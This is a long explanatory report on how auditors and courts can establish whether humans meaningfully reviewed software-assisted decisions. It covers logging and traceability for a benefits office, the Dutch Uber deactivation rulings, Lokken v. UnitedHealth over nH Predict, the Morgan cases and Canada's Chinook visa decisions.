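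Lin and colleagues trained a detector on hospital summaries that doctors had written before AI tools became widespread. It learned which sentences doctors tend to include, and it flags important ones that an AI summary lacks. In a test on 25 hospital stays, at least one of two doctors confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary. Each check cost $0.03 to $0.13, so checking 10,000 claims would cost $300 to $1,300. The benefits office would need to train its own version on summaries that caseworkers wrote themselves. It would also need to run the detector on the whole file, because a detector given only the documents labelled as evidence would miss the doctor's letter too.

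### The records a trace needs

Every person and tool has to use the same case number, or the auditor can't connect their records. DWP gives each scanned document a unique ID, so staff who receive a flag can call up the original. But its public record lists the model version as "N/A", and DWP deletes the data it used to classify each document. Unless DWP keeps fuller records internally, an auditor could find a document and its label but might not be able to repeat the classification.

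The clocks must also agree. Suppose the supplier's log uses Greenwich Mean Time and the office's uses British Summer Time. A summary created at 10:05 office time appears in the supplier's log as 09:05. A caseworker who approved the claim at 09:30 office time, before the summary existed, would seem to have had it for 25 minutes.

The office should save the summary the caseworker saw, the prompt and the model version, because a language model may write a different summary if run again. For the human review, *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) recommends recording who approved the decision, their authority, the information they had, what they decided and when, and any changes they made.

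Some of these records belong to suppliers, so the office needs a contract that gives it access. Cobbe and colleagues recommend having a way to audit suppliers or compel them to provide information. Somebody also has to combine the records. When several AI agents work across organisations, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns this job to whoever operates the software that coordinates them. By the same reasoning, the benefits office should do it if it runs the case-handling system.

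Protecting a log against tampering doesn't ensure that it is complete. Some systems link each entry to the one before it with a code that reveals any later change, but if the newest entries disappear, the remaining ones still match. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tested a database that confirmed entries before storing them safely. Crashes in five runs lost seven decisions in total, yet every log passed verification. Shaw found the losses by comparing the log with a separate list of requests. The benefits office could compare its decision log with the payments it made and the letters it posted.

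### Costs and objections

If tracing a claim takes ten hours, tracing 20 a year takes 200 hours, about 6% of the time that caseworkers need to read every claim properly. The first few will probably take longer, as people discover which records they don't have. A small organisation might manage only two or three a year, but that could still find a fault like the wrong label.

Storing the records can be fast. On a laptop, Shaw's system handled a median of 58.5 decisions a second for one customer. At that rate, a year's claims would take under three minutes. Reading the records is harder. Cobbe and colleagues warn that an organisation that records everything can make its process less transparent, because investigators can't find what matters. Janssen predicts that larger logs will add little unless they include the missing information about authority and timing. The office should therefore start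 from the questions an auditor will ask and keep the records that answer them.

Caseworkers may feel watched if a log records every document they open. Managers could use the log to rank caseworkers by speed, and caseworkers might then open documents just to have it recorded. The office can limit these problems by leaving out keystrokes and screen time and by using the log only for audits and appeals, not for appraisals. A log can also protect staff. In the June claim, it shows that the caseworker opened everything the summary cited. Without it, the person whose name is beside the refusal would probably be blamed.

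A full trace may also contain claimants' medical letters and details of their debts. Cobbe and colleagues warn that such records could harm people if they leaked, and could attract interest from law enforcement or surveillance programmes. The office can store links to the original documents instead of copies, restrict access and log every use. It should delete the records, but only after claimants have had time to appeal.

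Suppliers may refuse access to protect trade secrets. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who couldn't find out how software had calculated a rent subsidy, because the software belonged to a third party. An auditor mostly needs the inputs, output, version and settings for particular claims, not the source code. The supplier can show these under a confidentiality agreement. Bouzoukas also accepts redaction if a reviewer can still follow and verify the evidence. An auditor can also test the software without knowing how it works inside, by changing one input and comparing the outputs. If the supplier refuses even this test, the auditor should report that the office can't explain its own decisions.

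An office that expects to be audited may also learn to produce records that look good. Janssen acknowledges that a record can have everything an auditor needs and still be selective or false. Even honest records can mislead. In Shaw's main tests, the log included 287 decisions that never reached the program that requested them, so an entry didn't prove that anyone had acted on the decision. Cooke found that West Midlands officers had written some records long after the events, and that one officer had thrown away the handwritten notes of a key meeting after turning them into an email.

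Auditors can make it harder to fake records by choosing cases without warning and comparing the office's records with ones it doesn't control, such as the supplier's logs or the claimant's copy of a letter. The results of rerunning a case with one input changed are harder to fake than records, because they depend on what the tools and people do.

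## What courts can establish about human review

A court can order a supplier to hand over its logs and make a caseworker answer questions under oath, while both can refuse an auditor's requests. A court also has to decide the case when the evidence is unclear, so the law gives one side the burden of proof, and that side loses if it can't prove its case. Human review often leaves only a name and a timestamp as evidence, so the outcome can depend on which side has the burden.

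Courts can use these powers only when somebody sues. A claimant who doesn't know that software scored the claim has little reason to sue, and many cases settle before a judge rules on the facts. The court considers only the questions the law lets the claimant raise, and it relies mostly on evidence the two sides choose to present. A lawsuit can therefore reveal a great deal about one organisation's review without showing how common the same faults are elsewhere.

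### Two rulings on the same Uber deactivations

Uber permanently closed the accounts of four drivers whom it accused of fraud. The drivers argued that software had made the decisions, contrary to Article 22 of the GDPR. Two Dutch courts considered the case and disagreed about the human role in those decisions.

In the first case, Uber told the Amsterdam District Court that its software only flagged possible fraud. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, Uber said a specialised team then investigated the facts, using internal protocols and its own experience, and could close an account only if two employees agreed. On 11 March 2021, the court accepted this explanation and found that there had been meaningful human intervention.

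The drivers had not contested Uber's account of its team. Under Dutch civil procedure, a court treats an uncontested statement as proven (EU Law Analysis, 2021). The ruling is therefore weak evidence that two people examined each driver's case.

A month later, the same rule of procedure worked against Uber. Six other drivers said that its algorithm had unlawfully dismissed them, and Uber did not contest the case. Hills (2021) reports in *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* that the court accepted the drivers' account in a default judgment. The court ordered Uber to restore their accounts within a week, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). The main difference between the two cases was which side had stayed silent, so the results alone don't show that Uber had reviewed the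 first group of drivers and not the second.

The first four drivers appealed. Uber again said that people on its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had not shown this to be much more than a "purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*. Nobody had spoken to the drivers or heard their side. There were also no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a warning and a temporary block, then used the conversation to decide whether to close the account permanently.

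BDK Advokati reports that Uber's messages to three of the drivers did not explain what they had done wrong, while its message to the fourth described the behaviour. The court held that the decisions about those three drivers were solely automated, despite Uber's internal protocols.

A reviewer can consider a case properly without phoning anyone, so the lack of contact doesn't prove that the review was nominal. But the lack of contact matters more in a fraud case, because the accused is the person most likely to know the innocent explanation, if there is one. Abdifatah Abdalla, one of the drivers in the default judgment, lost his account after the app detected login attempts from two devices that were far apart. Uber accused him of sharing the account, which he denies.

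The appeal court mentioned examples and figures about contact with drivers. An auditor could have asked for more:

| Uber's account of its review | Records that could have supported it |
|---|---|
| The software only produced a signal | The share of signals that the team investigated and dismissed |
| The team investigated the facts | Notes on each driver, and a list of the data that staff opened |
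| Two employees had to agree | Separate entries by each employee, including cases in which they disagreed |
| Staff used their own knowledge and experience | Reasons that went beyond the software's signal |

The rule that two people must agree would have been stronger evidence if Uber could show that each person reached a view separately. As with the hospital double checks, a second employee who first sees a colleague's conclusion may add little.

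Only Uber could have produced these records, and the drivers had no way of knowing what happened in Kraków. Dutch law normally requires a party to prove the facts on which it relies, though slides published on Zwenneblog (2023) raise the question of whether a companion ruling of the same day partly reversed that burden. There is a good argument that the company should provide the proof, because the GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance.

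The appeal court also largely granted the drivers' requests for information about how the algorithms worked (Metikoš, 2023, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*). It did not let Uber use trade secrets to withhold relevant explanations (Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*). But winning such an order does not guarantee that drivers will get the information. According to the drivers' union, ADCU, the district court later found that Uber had failed to explain the decisions about two of the drivers, and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply (*Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*).

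A regulator can examine a claim in a company's defence even if no driver has disputed it. The Dutch data protection authority recently fined Uber after an investigation that followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber said it would appeal, so a court may also examine the evidence from that investigation.

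### A ruling on an algorithm that was never in general use

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, developed an algorithm that scores job seekers on their chances of finding work and sorts them into three groups. An adviser can change the group. The country's data protection authority prohibited the system in August 2020, before its planned nationwide launch. In 2023, Austria's highest administrative court sent the case back to the Federal Administrative Court, which had to establish, following the SCHUFA judgment, how much the score determined what advisers did.

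On 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court ruled that the decision remained with the advisers. The AMS had tested the algorithm but never introduced it nationwide, so there was no long record of ordinary decisions to examine. The ruling is best understood as a finding about rules and intended use, namely that the AMS meant advisers to make the decision and gave them the power to do so.

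Auditors call this design effectiveness. Poland's employment advisers also had the formal power to override the category their algorithm assigned, and they used it in 0.58% of cases. If the AMS put its system into use, an auditor would need new evidence of whether busy advisers questioned the score. In the case before the Amsterdam appeal court, by contrast, the company could describe a reasonable procedure but couldn't show what people had done under it.

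### A promise that physicians would decide

The most detailed court file on human review may come from *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a lawsuit in a US federal court in Minnesota. It concerns Medicare Advantage, through which private insurers provide Medicare, the government's health coverage mainly for older people. Lokken broke his leg and ankle in 2022, at 91. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*.

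His estate and other members allege that the insurer used a tool called nH Predict in place of physicians to deny coverage. The tool compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates, among other things, how long the patient will stay in a nursing facility. It belongs to naviHealth, a company in the UnitedHealth group.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrode them, but the breach of contract claims survived. UnitedHealthcare's coverage documents had stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The court can examine whether the company kept that promise without deciding whether any patient needed another week of care.

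*Lokken* is therefore an unusually direct dispute about human review. A physician who studied a patient's records and reached a poor conclusion would still have made the decision, as the insurer promised. If software denied coverage and no physician considered the case, the insurer could have broken its promise even if the patient didn't qualify for more care.

In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the members also make the unusual argument that they were harmed because they paid premiums for a claims review that the insurer didn't deliver, so their policies were worth less than they cost. A court that accepted this would have to put a price on the review. The insurer plans to rely on the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts generally don't second-guess prices filed with a regulator. A magistrate judge allowed the insurer to add this defence on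 1 September 2026 (*Minute Entry*, 2026).

### The insurer's account of who decides

UnitedHealth says that only medical directors, who are licensed physicians, can deny coverage as medically unnecessary. It describes the process for a patient who is already in a skilled nursing facility in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026):

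1. nH Predict estimates the length of the stay and the help the patient will need afterwards.
2. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, sets a date for reviewing whether the stay is still necessary. The coordinator can use the estimate but is responsible for the schedule.
3. On that date, the coordinator collects documents from the facility and either approves a longer stay or refers the case to a medical director.
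4. The medical director reviews the patient's clinical information and decides whether Medicare's criteria are met, without relying on nH Predict.

About 1,500 coordinators work on these continuing stays, and naviHealth has about 122 medical directors. New directors get eight to twelve weeks of training. If the account is accurate, a physician with authority and competence makes every denial.

The tool could still affect who gets a denial, because it helps determine when each case is reviewed. Suppose nH Predict estimates 14 days for one patient and 25 for another, and a coordinator schedules their reviews accordingly. The first patient faces a possible denial 11 days earlier, even if the medical director never sees either estimate. The coordinator also chooses which cases to refer. This resembles the benefits office's fraud queue, where a score can affect what happens to a claim before anybody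 reviews it.

Whether the medical director corrects for this depends on what happens in step 4. A director who reads the facility's records and asks whether the patient still needs daily skilled care could correct for it, but one who has only a coordinator's short summary might not. A sworn statement that directors review each case individually doesn't show how long they spend on each case or which records they open.

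Some evidence suggests that coordinators had less freedom than the insurer described. According to Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days, and staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. Even if the target applied to an average over many patients, it would discourage a coordinator from mostly exceeding the estimate or mostly falling short of it.

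A better-known figure from the lawsuit is less useful. The members allege that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals. These reversals are a good reason to investigate the other 9,980 denials, but they don't establish the 90% error rate that some people have claimed.

### The order of 9 March 2026

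In US civil cases, each side can demand documents and answers from the other before trial, a process called discovery. UnitedHealth wanted to limit discovery at first to whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named members' cases. A judge refused in September 2025, partly because splitting discovery would cause delay and duplication, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. The two sides continued to disagree about what UnitedHealth had to disclose.

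Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota settled much of this in the *Order* (2026) of 9 March. The members had to show that their requests were relevant, and the insurer then had to show that a request was irrelevant or too burdensome. The table lists the main results and what each kind of evidence could add to an assessment of human review.

| Evidence | Result | What it could help establish |
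|---|---|---|
| Evaluations, pay and discipline of medical directors and care coordinators who make recommendations | Must produce, back to November 2017 | Whether staff could depart from the estimate without harming their careers |
| Policies and training for skilled nursing facilities | Must produce, back to January 2017 | What changed when the tool arrived |
| Documents on the tool's design, goals and expected benefits | Must produce | Whether the company intended it to replace physicians' judgement |
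| Savings expected from buying naviHealth, for post-acute care | Must produce | Whether the company had a financial reason to want shorter stays |
| The internal AI Review Board's work on nH Predict, and its members' names | Must produce | Whether anyone oversaw the tool |
| Staff involved in ending coverage for 300 members | Must name | Who can testify about actual decisions |
| The tool's data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines | Refused | How it calculates an estimate |
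| Disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees | Refused | Little about the staff in these cases |
| The companies' overall value, revenue and profits | Refused | Little about the alleged breach |

The insurer had handed over material about the medical directors involved in nursing-facility claims, but resisted the request for material about other staff. Elkins held that documents about the coordinators were directly relevant too. Coordinators decide when to review a stay and whether to refer it, so a court that looked only at the person who signs a denial would miss pressure on the coordinators. For the same reason, an auditor of the benefits office should ask for the caseworkers' appraisals as well as the supervisor's.

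The insurer also objected to producing documents from before July 2019, when it began using nH Predict. Elkins disagreed, because a change in training, incentives or denials could be circumstantial evidence, from which a court can infer something it cannot observe directly. She cited a Senate investigation, which found that the insurer's denial rate for post-acute care had more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and the tool. But naviHealth took over the reviews in the same month that the tool came into use, so the rise alone can't show which of them caused it. The Allegheny researchers had to rule out a similar problem.

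The request about 300 members is a compromise, because the insurer said thousands of employees were involved in ending coverage. If the 300 were a random sample, and the evidence showed a proper physician's review for every denial, the insurer could argue with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of all denials lacked such a review. Elkins didn't specify how to choose the 300, and a sample that either side picked to suit its case would not support that conclusion.

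Refusing access to the source code matters less than it might seem, because the dispute is about how people used the estimates. But without the data and rules, the members' experts may be unable to test how changing one fact about a patient affects the estimate.

The members' request for policies from two other kinds of facility failed for a reason similar to the one behind Uber's first victory. The insurer filed a declaration that it doesn't use nH Predict there, and the members had no evidence to the contrary, so Elkins treated the policies as irrelevant. A party that starts with no inside information can find it hard to get any, because it needs some evidence to justify asking for more.

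The order doesn't establish that nH Predict replaced anyone. The insurer denies that the tool makes coverage decisions, and Elkins left that argument for later.

### Slow cases and a narrower audit

Getting this evidence takes a lot of work. By February 2026, UnitedHealth had applied 22 sets of search terms to the files of 16 people and other sources, which left 37,749 documents to review. It had handed over more than 5,500 documents, totaling nearly 55,000 pages. After the March order, it needed another month because some records went back almost nine years, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*.

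The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the members until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected. It set the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, four years after the case began. In September, Elkins moved one deadline and told the parties to propose changes to others, so those dates may slip. No court has decided whether the insurer broke its promise.

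UnitedHealth has meanwhile published its own review. *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports that the review found minor problems in how UnitedHealthcare develops the medical policies that inform approvals and denials, but did not evaluate how the insurer applies them. A review of policies can be finished within a reasonable time and can lead to corrections, but it can't establish who made the decisions under those policies, which is the question in *Lokken*.

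The lawsuit over Cigna's PxDx software, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, also has no decision on the merits. Patients filed it in California in July 2023. *The High-Stakes Healthcare AI Battles To Watch In 2026* (Albarazi, 2026) lists it with *Lokken* and a Kentucky case against Humana, another insurer that used nH Predict. Potter described the Cigna and Humana cases as still in progress in late September 2026, so the reported average of 1.2 seconds per denial, which Cigna disputes, remains an allegation that no court has tested at trial.

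### Why courts rarely question officials about their reasoning

The members in *Lokken* can question the company's representatives under oath, and in *Bock v. Pressler* the lawyer's working habits were central to the case. Someone who challenges a US government agency usually has much less freedom to ask how an official reached a decision. This limit comes from a dispute over the prices market agencies could charge for selling livestock in Kansas City.

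In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), agencies subject to maximum rates set by the Secretary of Agriculture alleged that he had acted without hearing or reading the evidence. The Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear". The Secretary did not have to sit through the hearing, and subordinates could collect, sift and analyse the evidence, but he had to consider and appraise it himself before deciding.

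This principle suits AI-assisted decisions well, because a language model that summarises a benefits file does some of the sifting that the Court allowed subordinates to do. The caseworker can use the summary, but if they only approve a conclusion, they have not considered the evidence as the Court required. The 1936 ruling doesn't settle how much of the file a person must read, and most current disputes about summaries would be about that.

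The case returned to the Supreme Court more than once. The agencies' lawyers had questioned the Secretary at length about how much of the record he had studied and whom he had consulted. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Court said he should never have had to answer these questions. It compared him with a judge, who cannot be cross-examined about the thinking behind a judgment.

Together, the rulings create a duty that is hard to enforce. An official must consider the evidence, but a person who suspects that the official failed to do so normally can't ask the official about it. Courts usually presume that officials did their job properly and judge the decision on the record the agency compiled.

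Without the restriction, an official who decides thousands of claims could spend more time testifying than deciding, and colleagues might stop giving frank advice. But the restriction developed for decisions where an official's signature was reasonable evidence that the official had thought about the matter. A signature is weaker evidence when software has prepared the answer and signing takes one click.

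The barrier to questioning officials about their reasoning has exceptions. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed such questions after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour, and left room for testimony where an agency had made no formal findings. In 2019, the Court relied partly on evidence from outside the agency's original record when it rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. A claimant who only suspects rubber-stamping will struggle to make a strong showing of bad faith, because the evidence is often inside the agency.

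Logs might avoid this problem. If the software recorded that a doctor's letter never appeared on the caseworker's screen, nobody would need to ask what the caseworker was thinking. The claimant would still have to persuade the court that the log belongs in the record, or that there is enough reason to look beyond the record.

### Canadian visa refusals and the quality of the reasons

Canadian courts have faced a similar question about Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool that shows immigration officers information from many applications at once so they can process them faster. The immigration department says Chinook doesn't make decisions. Applicants have argued that refusals prepared with it lack real human consideration.

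In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an Iranian applicant who had been denied a work permit raised this argument in the Federal Court. Justice Henry Brown rejected it. The evidence was that a visa officer had made the decision, although the judge accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input. He considered the use of AI irrelevant to whether the decision was reasonable, and said that to hold otherwise would "elevate process over substance".

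Under the Supreme Court of Canada's 2019 ruling in *Vavilov*, a person challenging a decision must show that it is unreasonable. The court examines the officer's reasons in light of the record. If an officer refuses a student for lack of money but ignores a bank statement showing sufficient funds, the court can set the refusal aside without finding out how the officer used Chinook.

This gives applicants a practical remedy, since they can compare the reasons with their own documents, and it avoids a long investigation into one official's working day. But it tests the explanation more than the review. A court may overturn a carefully considered decision because the officer wrote only two vague sentences, and may uphold a refusal that an officer approved without reading the file if the reasons address the main documents.

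That weakness becomes more serious when a caseworker can paste in reasons that a chatbot wrote, because a court that looked only at the reasons would have no cause for concern. Even if the reasons were correct and the decision reasonable, the claimant would not have received the human consideration that a law like Article 22A requires.

Under the Canadian test, a court asks whether the decision is justified, while under Article 22 it must first ask whether a human took a real part in the decision. An auditor therefore should not use a judgment that upheld a decision's reasons as evidence that somebody reviewed the case.

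### Who has to prove what

The cases differ as much in what each side had to do as in what the reviewers did.

| Case | What one side had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four Uber drivers, March 2021 | The drivers had to contest Uber's account | They didn't, so the court treated it as proven |
| Six other Uber drivers, April 2021 | Uber had to contest the drivers' account | It didn't, so the court accepted their claim |
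| Four Uber drivers on appeal, 2023 | Uber had to support its account with evidence | It failed to do so, and the court found three decisions solely automated |
| *Lokken* | The members have to prove that the insurer broke its promise about who decides | Undecided |
| The *Morgan* cases and later US rulings | A challenger normally needs strong evidence of bad faith to question an official's reasoning | Most challenges depend on the agency's record |
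| *Haghshenas* | The applicant had to show that the refusal was unreasonable | The refusal stood |

An auditor who reads a judgment should check whether the court found that a review was real, assumed it was because nobody disputed it, or never needed to decide. A finding against an organisation can mean only that it failed to prove its review was real. The Amsterdam appeal court held that Uber hadn't proved its review was more than symbolic, but an employee in Kraków may still have studied a driver's data and kept no useful record of it.

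Suppose a claimant sues the benefits office, and the log contains only a recommendation, a refusal, a caseworker's name and a timestamp. The log doesn't show whether anyone considered the claim, so whichever side has the burden of proof on that question will probably lose, regardless of what the caseworker actually did.

Civil courts generally ask whether a fact is more likely than not, so the claimant might use statistics. The office's two caseworkers have 800 hours a year for review, enough to read 2,400 of the 10,000 claims properly. At least 76% of claims therefore didn't get a proper reading, so a claim picked at random is much more likely than not to be one of them.

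The office could reply that its caseworkers give priority to refusals. Reading all 2,000 claims it refuses each year would take about 667 of the 800 hours, leaving about one minute for each claim it pays. The staffing figures are therefore consistent with a full reading of every refused claim, including this one. Courts are also reluctant to decide what happened to one person from a percentage alone, because the same percentage would apply to people whose files somebody read.

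More specific evidence would be much stronger, such as a log showing that the caseworker had the claimant's file open for 21 seconds, or that 160 refusals went out in a single afternoon. Disclosure is valuable mainly because it can provide evidence about one person's claim where there was only a general suspicion about an office.

If the office bore the burden, it would lose some cases in which a caseworker had read the file carefully but left no trace, and it might respond by requiring notes that take time away from reading. Putting the burden on claimants has a larger drawback, since they can't see the office's screens, staffing plans or emails. The office can set up its software at little expense to record which documents a caseworker opens, but claimants can't create that record themselves. This is a good reason to require the office to produce evidence of its review once a claimant has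 raised a plausible doubt, even if the claimant has to prove the rest of the case.

The burden of proof also affects which records an office creates. Courts can penalise a party that destroys relevant evidence when it expects a lawsuit, but they have less power over one that never created any. An office's lawyers have little reason to recommend a better log if an empty one helps the office win. Making the office lose when its log is empty gives it a reason to record, before anybody sues, what its caseworkers open and why they agree with the tool.
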